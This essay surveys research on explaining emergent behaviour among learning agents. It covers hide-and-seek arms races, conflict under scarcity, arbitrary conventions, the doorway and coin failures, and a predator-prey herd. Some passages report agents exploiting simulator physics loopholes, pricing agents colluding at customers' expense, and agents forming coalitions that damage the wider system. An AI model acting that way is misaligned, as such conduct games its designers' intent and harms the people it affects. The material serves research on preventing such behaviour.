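# Explaining emergent behaviour in groups of learning AI agents

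## Learning agents, shared environments and what counts as an explanation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial, error and reward in a shared environment. Each program, called an agent, observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Researchers have used the method for board games and video games, traffic control, robotics and routing data through networks. Agents that learn side by side often develop habits that nobody programmed into any one of them. They may divide up the work, block one another in a doorway or, as sellers in a market, keep prices high. Something similar happens among language-model agents, which are large language models that act through tools such as a web browser, often over many steps.

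Some of these habits do harm, which the people who build or inspect such systems would like to prevent. It is an open question whether they must know how a harmful habit arose in order to prevent it. Discussing this question requires a few exact terms, most of which an invented example can illustrate. Two robots are in a storeroom with a box too heavy for either to lift alone. They can lift it only if they grip opposite ends and lift at the same moment.

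### From one agent to several

Take first a single robot and a box that it can lift alone. At each time step t the robot receives an observation (its own position and that of the box), chooses an action (a step in one of four directions, a grip or a lift) and receives a reward, which is a number that the designer has attached to what just happened. Let the reward be −1 for every step without a lift and +10 for the lift. The robot's policy, π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action; usually a neural network does this job. Learning consists of adjusting the network so that the policy earns a higher discounted return,

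Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a lift after three steps yields −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. A lift after six steps yields about 0.63. Nobody instructs the robot to hurry, but hurrying pays.

With two robots the problem becomes a Markov game. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) defines such a game as a list of seven items, ⟨D, S, Z, Ω, J, T, R⟩. D is the set of agents, here the two robots. S is the set of states, each a complete description of the storeroom at one moment. A robot seldom sees the whole state, so the function Ω gives each robot its own local observation from the set Z. J is the set of joint actions, which combine one action from each robot at the same step; six actions for each robot make 36 for the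 pair. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and joint action. T also keeps the box on the floor unless both robots lift. R gives each robot its reward. The game is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and joint action.

The two robots' policies form the joint policy, π = (π₁, π₂), and each robot's expected return depends on both. Robot 1 can walk to its end, grip and lift perfectly and still collect only −1s because robot 2 is across the room. We therefore can't judge how good π₁ is without knowing π₂, which keeps changing while both robots learn. This difficulty is known as non-stationarity. If both robots receive the +10, their interests coincide. If only the first to grip receives it, they must cooperate to lift but compete to grip, and will probably get in each other's way.

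### Agents that trained together and agents that trained apart

The robots in the storeroom can learn in a decentralised way, with each adjusting its own policy from its own observations and rewards. They can also train under central supervision and then act without it. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) treats MADDPG as representative of this second approach. In MADDPG, a second network called the critic estimates the return from the observations and actions of all agents, while each policy receives only its own agent's observation. The critic stabilises training but is not used when the trained robots make decisions. Grupen still prefers decentralised learning, arguing that it is closer to what agents will face when they learn alongside people.

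In self-play, one policy practises with or against copies or earlier versions of itself. Programs for chess and Go have learned this way. In the storeroom, the same policy would control both ends of the box, so any quirk of timing at one end would be matched by the same quirk at the other.

All these robots have practised with each other, or at least with a copy. But a factory that buys one robot from each of two vendors has a pair that has never practised together. Unfortunately, the literature uses "independent" for both cases. Grupen uses decentralised learning for agents that share an environment, while Altmann and colleagues "train the agents independently", meaning that each learns alone and the two first meet in the test.

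The results of those tests show why the difference matters. In one small grid world, the two agents start in adjoining rooms, equally far from the only door, and each has its target in the other's room. Each has learned the shortest route, so they reach the door at the same step. Neither can pass, and they stay there until the run ends after 30 steps. In a second grid world, the agents collect coins. One agent keeps heading for coins that its partner reaches first, so it trails behind for the whole run and collects none.

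Neither agent in the doorway has a habit of blocking doors, so studying the training of either one would not reveal such a habit. The explanation is that each trained without the other. The case is different if the two storeroom robots have practised together for a million attempts and robot 2 now always waits for robot 1 to grip first. Their shared history explains this behaviour. At some point robot 1 happened to be early more often, robot 2 adapted to that, and robot 1 adapted to robot 2. Explaining the behaviour of agents that trained together therefore means tracing how they adjusted to each other, while for agents that trained apart it means finding which of their habits don't fit together and which situation exposes this.

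### Emergent behaviour

Both the jam at the door and the custom of letting robot 1 grip first are examples of emergent behaviour, which means patterns in a group's behaviour that arise from interaction and that nobody specified for any single agent. The idea is older than learning agents. Fromm (2005), in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, counts a property of a system as emergent if no fundamental element of the system has it. The order of gripping qualifies because a single robot has no such order, just as a single grain of sand has no slope. Altmann and colleagues have turned the idea into a formal test that compares what the group does with a specification of what it should do.

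Fromm sorts emergence into four types, mainly by the feedback involved. Type I has no feedback from the whole to the parts, though neighbouring parts may still set each other off, as in an avalanche. The function of a clock is one example, and two robots that follow a fixed script and lift a box on the count of twenty would be another. In type II, the whole acts back on the parts. If each robot watches the tilt of the box and corrects for it, both robots affect the tilt, and the tilt affects what each robot does next. This kind of feedback can dampen deviations, which gives stable patterns such as the foraging of ants, or amplify them, which gives fads and market bubbles. Type III has many feedbacks at once and includes systems whose parts learn and adapt. Type IV is the rare appearance of a new level of organisation, and Fromm's examples are life and culture.

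The types also differ in how predictable they are. According to Fromm, type I is predictable, type II is predictable in principle but not in every detail, type III is chaotic or not predictable at all, and type IV is not predictable even in principle. Altmann and colleagues place multi-agent systems mostly in types II and III. If they are right, we cannot expect to predict from the rules of the storeroom what two learning robots will end up doing. Explanation may still be possible, because we can often follow a process as it happens, or reconstruct it afterwards, even if we could not have predicted it.

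The definition of emergence covers useful, harmless and harmful behaviour. If robot 2 learns to treat robot 1's last step as a signal to get ready, the habit is useful. If the pair always turns once on the spot before setting off, the habit is harmless apart from the lost time. If the two learn to swing the box across a walkway because that route is shorter, people may get hurt. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* makes the same point about groups of language models that play naming games, in which the players must agree on a name for a thing. Strong collective biases can arise among individually unbiased agents, and a small committed minority can overturn an established convention. The survey calls these mechanisms "neutral in themselves", though open to abuse. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports experiments with plainly worse outcomes. Agents that each pursued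 their own objective within the rules could, without any of them malfunctioning, settle on arrangements that suited them, or a coalition of them, but damaged the system as a whole.

### What an explanation explains, and for whom

Suppose the robots swing the box across the walkway and someone asks why. The question may be about one action, such as why robot 2 stepped left at that moment. The answer is that it observed robot 1 moving left at the other end. If the question is about one agent's policy, the answer is that robot 2 follows whichever way the other end moves. If it is about the group's strategy, the answer is that robot 1 leads, robot 2 follows and the pair takes the short way. These three answers all describe the finished robots. Another kind of answer describes how training produced the behaviour. The reward penalised steps but did not depend on the walkway. Robot 1 tried the short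 way early on, when robot 2 had already learned to follow, and from then on the long way never gave a higher reward.

The literature on explaining reinforcement learning deals mostly with the narrower of these questions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews over 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or a single action. It has no category for the strategy of a group or for the training process as such, although an earlier classification by Milani and colleagues has one for methods that trace behaviour to past experience or to parts of the decision problem. Saulières also reports that the field has not agreed on a single classification.

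The most useful explanation also depends on who is asking. A developer can change the reward and retrain the robots, so an account of the training process is most useful to her. Terry (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists questions a developer might ask, including which conditions in a system allow an emergent behaviour and "How can I change this system to prevent this emergent behavior". An auditor, who did not build the robots and may have no record of their training, needs statements he can test on the finished pair. The user, who works in the storeroom, wants to know where the box will go next.

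Researchers can explain an agent in two ways. They can build it so that people can read its policy directly, for example as a decision tree or a short list of rules ("if the other robot has gripped, grip; if both have gripped, lift"). Or they can train an ordinary neural network and explain it afterwards without changing its design, which is called post hoc explanation. A common post hoc tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept such as "the other robot has gripped" from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the network carries that information.

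Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue for post hoc explanation in multi-agent systems, because models that are readable by design scale poorly and lack the flexibility needed for complex tasks and multi-agent dynamics. Grupen notes that readable designs also often perform worse, and that some need people to supply a rich set of human concepts. However, a readable policy lets people inspect what actually chooses the actions, whereas a post hoc explanation is a separate claim about the network and may be wrong. For example, finding a concept with a probe doesn't show that the policy uses it.

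Being able to read each agent's rule is not always enough to explain what a group does. In the doorway example, Altmann and colleagues tested both learning agents and planning agents, which do not learn and simply compute an efficient route to the target. Anyone can read that rule, but two of these planners jammed in the door exactly as the learning agents did, and the jam is not part of either planner's rule.

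### The safety claim

The evidence at issue is for the claim that harmful group behaviour can be prevented more reliably if one understands how the agents came to learn it. The claim is appealing because it seems reasonable that a harmful habit is easier to stop while it forms than after the agents have built further habits on top of it. Grupen makes a related argument about AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in their second game, which many viewers first took for a mistake. He writes that one has to understand how AlphaGo learns to understand how such a move could occur. He may well be right, but his argument is about explaining a move, not preventing one.

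The doorway experiments come closer to prevention. Altmann and colleagues traced both failures to a gap between what the designer wanted from the pair and what each agent's rewards and observations expressed, and then changed the rewards or the observations. For the learning agents at the door, they added a waypoint that sent one of them on a two-step detour. The agents then no longer met in the doorway and finished in 13 steps on average. The worlds are tiny, and training converged in only six of ten runs, but the researchers did find the cause and then remove it, which is the order proposed in the claim. The cause was in the design of the task, though. A record of how the agents had changed during training would have added nothing, because the planners had no training and failed in the same way.

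Opinions differ on whether people need to understand emergent behaviour before trying to control it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that better theory and experiments on emergence should come before tools for monitoring groups of agents and intervening in them. It acknowledges that exploratory studies with large numbers of state-of-the-art systems in realistic environments are very hard to carry out. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) proposes steering the group from above, with rewards that a program learns from global objectives, instead of just observing the dynamics as they unfold. If this works well enough, people could prevent unwanted group behaviour without learning how it arises.

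So the claim is comparative, and the evidence for it must be too. Suppose two teams have the same pair of robots. One team has checkpoints, which are copies of each robot saved at intervals during training. The other has only the finished robots and the power to change their rewards. The claim holds to the extent that the first team prevents harm that the second would have missed or caught too late.

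## How interaction produces strategies that nobody specified

Whether a record of training helps to prevent harm depends partly on how groups of agents develop their strategies. Competing agents may repeatedly push each other to change strategy. Agents that had no conflict may start fighting when resources become scarce, and partners with the same goal may settle by chance on a convention that outsiders cannot follow. Sometimes a group fails even when every agent does what its designer asked.

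### Arms races

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduces the autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that learning agents generate for one another. It uses Go as an example. A single player who places black stones on an empty board, aiming to surround as much territory as possible, soon finds that a ring of stones along the edge achieves this, and then has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones produces a game that has occupied people for thousands of years.

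A challenge, in this sense, is a change in how well a policy does compared with the alternatives. Suppose player 1 changes strategy. The rules and rewards stay the same, but player 2's best reply changes, and once player 2 has learned the new reply, player 1 has a new problem. This non-stationarity makes learning in groups difficult, but here it is also a source of new behaviour. To discover anything, an agent that learns alone has to try actions that look inferior. Agents in an autocurriculum can do what looks best at the moment and still end up in unfamiliar situations, because the others keep changing what is best.

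Such a sequence need not produce better strategies. If everyone in a population plays rock, the best reply is paper. Once everyone plays paper, the best reply is scissors, and then rock again. Agents can also cycle in more complicated games if they forget how to beat strategies that have gone out of use. Successful self-play programs therefore usually practise against many of their older versions as well as the latest. Leibo and colleagues proposed all this as a hypothesis about where innovation comes from. Six months later, researchers at OpenAI published an experiment in which readers can follow such a sequence step by step.

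In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and neither team was rewarded for hiding or seeking. After that, the hiders received +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents that strayed too far from the play area received −10. No part of the reward depended directly on boxes or ramps. All agents ran copies of one policy, each acting on its own observations. The same strategies also appeared,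 more slowly, when each agent had its own policy.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to use their head start to push boxes together or against walls and lock them, which gave them a shelter that the seekers could not enter. The shelter made ramps useful to the seekers, who had had little use for them before, but the seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to move a ramp up to the shelter and jump inside. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before they built anything. They probably learned this so quickly because they already knew how to drag and lock things, whereas a seeker has to fetch a ramp, place it against the right wall and climb it before the ramp is any help.

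Baker and colleagues thought the sequence would end there, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to move a box to one of the locked ramps, climb from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes, as well as the ramps, before building their shelter.

The seekers could ride a box because the simulator lets an agent move by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is standing on the ground. If the agent has grabbed the box beneath it, the box moves too. The agents found other loopholes like this. Some hiders ran away behind a shield of boxes. Packt Hub, a website for software developers, also lists hiders that exploited contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers that launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known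 its environment supported some of the agents' strategies. In a variant where the hiders had to protect 50 food pellets, the researchers expected them to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used their head start to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in.

How many phases the agents reached depended heavily on the training conditions. Baker and colleagues report the sequence from three training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run. Without walls, teams of one to three agents reached only four of the six phases, and a lone hider against a lone seeker reached two. Agents trained on much smaller batches of experience never learned to lock the ramps away. In a separate timing of the standard set-up, learning to do so took 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, against about 110 million in the sequence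 above. The researchers also trained agents that were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states instead of for hiding or seeking. These agents moved objects about with no obvious aim, which supports the view that the hiders built forts because of their opponents, not merely because boxes were available.

Each strategy in the sequence counters an earlier one by the other side. Someone who inspected only the final hiders would see them lock ramps that no seeker was trying to use. The training history would explain why. Leaving a ramp unlocked and watching the finished seekers would also reveal the reason, but only if they have not forgotten how to use it.

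### Scarcity

Hide-and-seek sets the teams against each other by design, but conflict can also arise between agents that earn nothing by harming each other. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues had already shown this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid for 1 point each, and a picked apple grows back after a fixed time. Each agent can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other agent for a while but earn no points. Each agent had its own small neural network and treated the other as part of its surroundings. The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out, trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting, and measured how often they fired.

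The agents became more aggressive when apples grew back more slowly or when a hit kept the rival away for longer. If apples are scarce, every apple the rival takes leaves one fewer for the agent, and hitting the rival with the beam gives the agent some time alone with the rest. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, removing the rival brings no advantage. The differences between settings emerged early and mostly lasted. When further training did change how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

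To find out what kind of conflict this was, the researchers took peaceful agents from the mild settings and aggressive agents from the harsh ones, let them play each other in all combinations, and entered the average rewards in two-by-two tables. Most of the social dilemmas in these tables were prisoner's dilemmas. In a textbook version of that game, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Both players would still be better off if both cooperated. In Gathering, two aggressive agents take turns knocking each other out, so each has at least some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never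 does.

The same researchers built a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. As the radius or the bonus for joint captures grew, the wolves hunted together more often. They did so in two ways that nobody had prescribed. Some pairs met first and then hunted side by side. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before striking.

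Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while paying little attention to the other agent, but it must attend to the other to aim a beam at it. In Wolfpack, hunting together requires that attention, while hunting alone is easy. Both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma when reduced to a table of rewards, so the table alone could not have predicted the opposite effects. The networks were very small, with two layers of 32 units by default, so the result is a poor basis for predicting how larger systems will behave. It is still evidence against the idea that more capable agents must become either more peaceful or more aggressive in general.

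Gathering has since become a standard test environment. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses a version in which apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so greedy picking reduces everyone's later harvest. The 2019 essay on autocurricula by Leibo and colleagues describes work on similar shared resources in which some agents learned to punish those that took too much. Cooperation between agents can harm others, though, as when pricing programs stop undercutting each other and raise profits at customers' expense.

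### Conventions

Two agents that share every reward may still have to choose between equally good ways of working together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces this problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating. If they choose the same one, both receive its value, and otherwise they receive nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and one is worth 0.9.

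Agents that learn this game together soon agree on one of the nine 1-point levers. If, early in training, agent 2 happens to pull one of them 12 per cent of the time and each of the other levers a little less than 10 per cent, that lever is the best choice for agent 1. Agent 1 then starts to pull it more often, which makes it an even better choice for agent 2, and this continues until both settle on it. In the experiment, agents trained by self-play earned the full 1.0 with their training partners but failed completely with partners from other training runs, which had settled on other levers.

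For two strangers, the best choice is the lever worth 0.9. Nothing distinguishes the other nine from one another, so two strangers who both pick among those will match only one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. The odd lever is worth less but both can find it. Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method. Ordinary self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest expected return J(π₁, π₂). Their method, Other-Play, instead maximises the average of

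J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all relabellings φ that leave the game itself unchanged, such as a swap of two 1-point levers. An agent can no longer rely on "the third lever" if its partner's third lever may be any of nine. Agents trained in this way chose the 0.9 lever both in training and with strangers.

Researchers have followed up this work mostly with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a convention that agents can learn, in which the hint "blue" means "play your first card from the left". This works very well with a partner who has learned the same convention but badly with anyone else. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that, in three-player games with a maximum score of 25, agents trained with Other-Play scored 23.98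 with copies of themselves but only 17.36 in groups drawn from different training runs. Evidently relabelling does not remove every such convention. The gap was much smaller for the method proposed in that paper, whose most basic version uses no conventions at all. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes the original proof that Other-Play is optimal as informal and reformulates the problem.

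In all these games the partners have no preference about which convention they adopt. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied agents that do. They placed 24 agents in a world with berries of five colours. Each agent received 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and it could replant unripe berries in a colour of its choice. Berries ripened faster when there were more of the same colour, so every agent could benefit if the group settled on a single colour, but different agents preferred different ones. The agents did not plan ahead or reason about each other, and learned only from the rewards of their own actions. They nevertheless established conventions and sometimes switched between them, even working against their own favourite colour when coordination required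 it. The strength of the agents' preferences and the visibility of a colour both affected the outcome, so chance may select a convention, but some conventions are more likely than others from the start.

Explaining a convention means answering two questions. In the lever game, the first is why the agents agree on a lever at all, which the rules explain. The second is why they agree on the third lever in particular. That depends on the random seed and on what happened early in training, so answering it requires a record of training. The first question is usually more important for safety, because changing the rules or the training method affects all the conventions that might arise, not only the one that did.

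### A shared goal divided among agents

The agents in the two grid worlds of Altmann and colleagues had no history together, so neither an arms race nor a convention can explain how they failed. The researchers look for the cause in the way a designer divides a goal for the group into goals for its members. Let F be a specification, which is a test that a policy either passes or fails. A property of the group is emergent, in their definition, if

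F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

where ∧ means "and". On the left is the verdict on the joint policy. On the right is the verdict that one would get by testing each member separately and requiring all of them to pass. In the doorway example, each agent alone reaches its target, so the right side is true, but the pair gets stuck and the left side is false. The inequality also holds the other way round. Neither of the two storeroom robots can lift the heavy box alone, but together they can.

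This definition is useful because one can apply it without deciding whether a behaviour is surprising, but it excludes some behaviour that nobody asked for. For example, if no specification forbids the robots from turning once on the spot before setting off, that habit doesn't count as emergent. Altmann and colleagues are mainly interested in failures, and later in their paper they narrow the term to cases where the agents meet their individual specifications but the group doesn't do what the designer wanted.

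One explanation for failures in groups of learning agents is that the designer's goal is approximated twice. First, the designer translates a global goal into rewards and observations for each agent. Then a learning algorithm or a planner turns these into a policy. The policy may fall short of the individual specification, as any trained program may. But even a perfect policy cannot make up for what the designer lost in the first step, such as the fact that another agent will be using the same door.

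In the coin world, both agents received −1 for every step and +50 for every coin, and the learning agents observed only their own position and that of the nearest coin. Five coins lay on a quarter circle. The agent on the left was equally far from the top-left and bottom-right coins, so its choice between them was arbitrary. If it chose the bottom-right coin, the other agent got there four steps earlier and then collected the remaining coins, with the first agent always behind it. Collecting all five took 20 steps, as many as the second agent would have needed alone.

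To break the tie for learning agents, the researchers changed how an agent measures its distance to a coin. If another agent is on the path, the distance to that agent, in this case 4, is added to the total, which makes the coin at the top left the better choice. Planning agents choose routes by cost alone, so for them the researchers slightly lowered the cost of steps towards the top of the grid. After either repair, the left agent collected the two upper coins and its partner the other three. In a further test with 20 random arrangements of 2 to 12 coins, both types of agent showed the chase in 15 of them. The repairs saved at least four steps on average.

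The planners needed a stronger intervention at the doorway than the learning agents, which needed only a waypoint. Altmann and colleagues changed the penalty for steps across both rooms, so that the route with the lowest total penalty led one planner around the middle of its room while the other passed through the door. The pair then needed 16.8 steps on average, compared with 13 for the learning agents with the waypoint.

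These repairs are rather fragile. The one for the coins can fail if two paths cross only just before a coin, because the extra cost comes too late. The distorted costs fit one map, and designers have to know what the group should do before they can notice it doing something else. Training was also unreliable. Besides the four doorway runs, one of ten coin runs did not converge, and the researchers left it out of the evaluation. Since the agents trained separately, the experiments do not show whether they would have learned to give way if they had trained together.

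### From a simple reward to a herd

In hide-and-seek, the researchers could describe each new strategy by watching the agents, and the reasons for the strategies were fairly obvious. A swarm's movement is harder to interpret. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained predators and prey together. When a predator touched a prey, the predator received +1 and the prey −1. Agents also received small penalties for accelerating, turning and, in walled areas, touching a wall. Nothing in the reward encouraged the prey to form groups, but in open space with predators they drew together and turned to face the same way. Without predators they still aligned but did not draw closer, and inside walls they swirled in a circle.

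To explain the herd, Mi and colleagues first asked which observations influenced a single prey. They used SHAP, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs, and found that the position of the nearest predator most strongly influenced how a prey turned. They then checked such results by retraining the prey without certain inputs. Prey that could not observe which way their neighbours were facing still formed aligned groups, but prey without information on relative positions did not coordinate at all. Acceleration was unimportant, since prey that always accelerated at full strength still formed compact groups.

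To explain the herd, the researchers placed an imaginary prey, invisible to the real agents, at every point of the area in turn and recorded which way the trained policy would make it turn. The resulting map shows that this direction changes abruptly along the lines where a prey is equally far from its two nearest predators, which are the boundaries of a Voronoi diagram. Prey on either side of such a line turn in different directions to escape different predators. A prey that leaves the line in either direction gets closer to one of them, so the line is a good place for an animal that loses points only when a predator touches it. Because this is true for every prey, they all head for the same lines and meet there. They can form a herd this way even if no prey seeks company.

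Unlike a description, this account also implies what the prey will do when conditions change. If the predators move, the lines move, and the herd should follow. The researchers held the predators still, released them and stopped them again. The prey stayed about 0.05 units from the nearest line while the predators stood still, fell behind when they moved and returned within 30 seconds after they stopped. The prey fell further behind when the predators were twice as fast as the prey. In three older flocking models with hand-written rules, the prey stayed about twice as far from the line.

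To study the swirl, Mi and colleagues made each prey perceive the nearest predator as being at the prey's own position, which removed all information about the threat's direction. The prey kept circling, and the critic estimated lower returns close to the walls. Both findings suggest that the prey swirl to avoid the walls. In a separate task, robots had to fill a given shape. A similar map showed that the most attractive region moved from the centre of the shape to its edge as the centre filled up. This is a weaker case of emergence, because the reward required the robots to be inside the shape, avoid collisions and move towards free space.

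The explanation of the herd does not cover why the prey also align when there are no predators, and so no lines for them to gather on. The penalty for turning may contribute, as it favours a steady course, but it would not explain why all the prey choose the same course. The map also shows only where a trained prey tends to go, not whether the prey first learned to flee and then ended up in a herd, or learned both at once. To find out, one would have to draw the same map for checkpoints from different stages of training.

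## Why a group of learning agents is harder to explain than one agent

Mi and colleagues explained their herd with a single map of where a trained prey would turn. Few groups can be explained this way. To explain one agent, a researcher can try out its alternative actions, inspect its network, ask what it would have done in other circumstances, or show that its behaviour earns the most reward. When several agents learn together, each of these methods can fail for different reasons.

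### Too many combinations to try

To find out why a robot stepped left, a developer can return it to the same state, make it take each of its other five actions and compare the results. Five robots with six actions each have 6⁵ = 7,776 possible combinations of actions at every step. A fast simulator might still work through the roughly 60 million sequences of actions that one robot can produce over ten steps, but five robots can produce about 8 × 10³⁸. *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, by Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, describes interpreting several agents over time as combinatorially more complex than interpreting individual decisions.

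Learning is harder to simulate in games with more players because the number of payoffs grows exponentially with the number of players. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 10¹⁰ payoffs per player, or 10¹¹ in all. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) therefore simulated only small games in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* and used mathematical analysis for larger ones.

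These figures somewhat overstate the problem. The robots choose separately, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions, and 30 numbers describe what all five robots are likely to do in a given state. But the outcome depends on the whole combination, and perhaps only one of the 7,776 combinations makes the robots drop the box on someone. A developer may know exactly how each robot behaves and still not know which combination is dangerous. However, a single robot with 7,776 actions would present the same problem, so the number of combinations does not distinguish groups from single agents.

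### A task that changes during training

Explanations of one agent usually assume that its surroundings respond to it in the same way throughout training. In a group this is false even if the designer changes nothing. Suppose for simplicity that every agent sees the whole state s, and write a₋ᵢ for the actions of all agents except agent i. Agent i must choose its action aᵢ before it knows what the others will do, so the transitions it experiences are an average over their policies:

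Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ∏ πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

The sum runs over all the joint actions a₋ᵢ that the other agents could take, and the product runs over all agents j other than i. T describes the physics of the storeroom and stays the same. Tᵢ also depends on the other agents' policies, so it changes whenever one of them learns. The same averaging applies to agent i's rewards, so both Tᵢ and the averaged rewards are non-stationary.

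A doorway shows how much can follow from it. Two agents approach from opposite sides, and each can go or wait. Going pays 1 if the other agent waits and −5 if both go, and waiting pays 0. If the other agent goes with probability q, the expected reward for going is

(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−5) = 1 − 6q

Going is therefore better than waiting only if q is below 1/6. Suppose agent 2 at first goes one time in ten. Going is then worth 0.4 to agent 1, which learns to go. If agent 2 later goes three times in ten, going is worth −0.8 to agent 1, which learns to wait even though the door, the rewards and its abilities have not changed.

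Someone who compares agent 1's network before and after the change will find that it now favours waiting. They may also find that its estimate of the reward for going has dropped, and infer that collisions have become more common. But the cause is a change in another network, which can't be seen in agent 1's. Agent 1 can't identify the cause either. As *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* points out, learning agents of this kind have no knowledge of the game they are playing and interact with the others only through the rewards they receive. Agent 1 might not be able to tell a hastier partner from a door that has begun to slam, because both could have the same effect on its rewards.

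Non-stationarity also causes problems for methods that summarise an agent's training by picking out a few important moments. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* that these methods work less well in multi-agent settings, where the notable events may be widely spread. In the doorway example, the important moment in agent 1's training is when agent 2 learned something.

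### What would have happened otherwise

Many explanations rest on a counterfactual, such as "if the robot had waited, it would not have hit the shelf". In a group, such a statement can have several meanings. Suppose agent 1 goes through a door at step 3 while agent 2 waits, then agent 2 goes through at step 4, and we want to know whether they would have collided if agent 1 had waited one more step. If we hold agent 2 to its recorded actions, both enter the doorway at step 4 and collide. If we let agent 2 follow its policy, it may see agent 1 still there and wait again. With a single agent, we face this choice only for that agent's own later actions.

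*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) shows how much of an action's effect can come through the agents' later actions. In one of its simulations, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82 per cent probability of success. The researchers then kept the original treatment at step 10 but had the clinician and the assistant act afterwards as they would have after the override. This raised the probability of success by about 37 percentage points, or 45.6 per cent of the total effect. The researchers attribute the other 54.4 per cent to the override's direct influence on the patient's condition.

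A simpler calculation, which changes the treatment but keeps all later actions as recorded, generally gives a different number for this second share, and the two parts then no longer add up to the total. We therefore can't say how much an action contributed "by itself" without specifying what the other agents do in the meantime.

Learning agents add a further ambiguity because they may respond to a change with a new policy as well as new actions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions made before the agents choose their policies from those made afterwards. Agents can adapt to the first kind. After the second kind, they keep their policies even if these no longer make sense (*Discovering Agents*, 2022). Suppose agent 2 goes one time in ten, and the penalty for a collision is raised from 5 points to 11. Going would then give agent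 1 an average of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 points. If the higher penalty takes effect after training, agent 1 keeps going and takes that loss. If it had applied from the start, agent 1 would have learned to wait and would lose nothing.

Agent 2 might also have learned something else. The two could then have settled on either of two equilibria, one in which agent 1 goes and one in which agent 2 does, and the penalty does not determine which. In such cases, Hammond and colleagues ask what holds in every equilibrium. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to interventions that only some of the agents know about when they choose their policies.

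Even when everyone agrees on what a counterfactual means, records of behaviour may not be enough to determine whether it is true, because different causal models can fit the same observations but give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore have to assume, among other things, that the chance influences on different agents and states are independent. The problem also exists for single agents, but the independence assumption is more doubtful when several agents can react to something that the record omits.

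### Causes outside an agent's view

Most agents see only part of their surroundings. Robot 1 may stop in an otherwise empty corridor because robot 2, just ahead of it, has stopped, and robot 2 may have stopped because it saw robot 3 coming round a corner. A method that marks the inputs with the most influence on a network's output will correctly mark robot 2 as the reason robot 1 stopped. But robot 3 is not among robot 1's inputs, so no analysis of robot 1's network alone can identify it.

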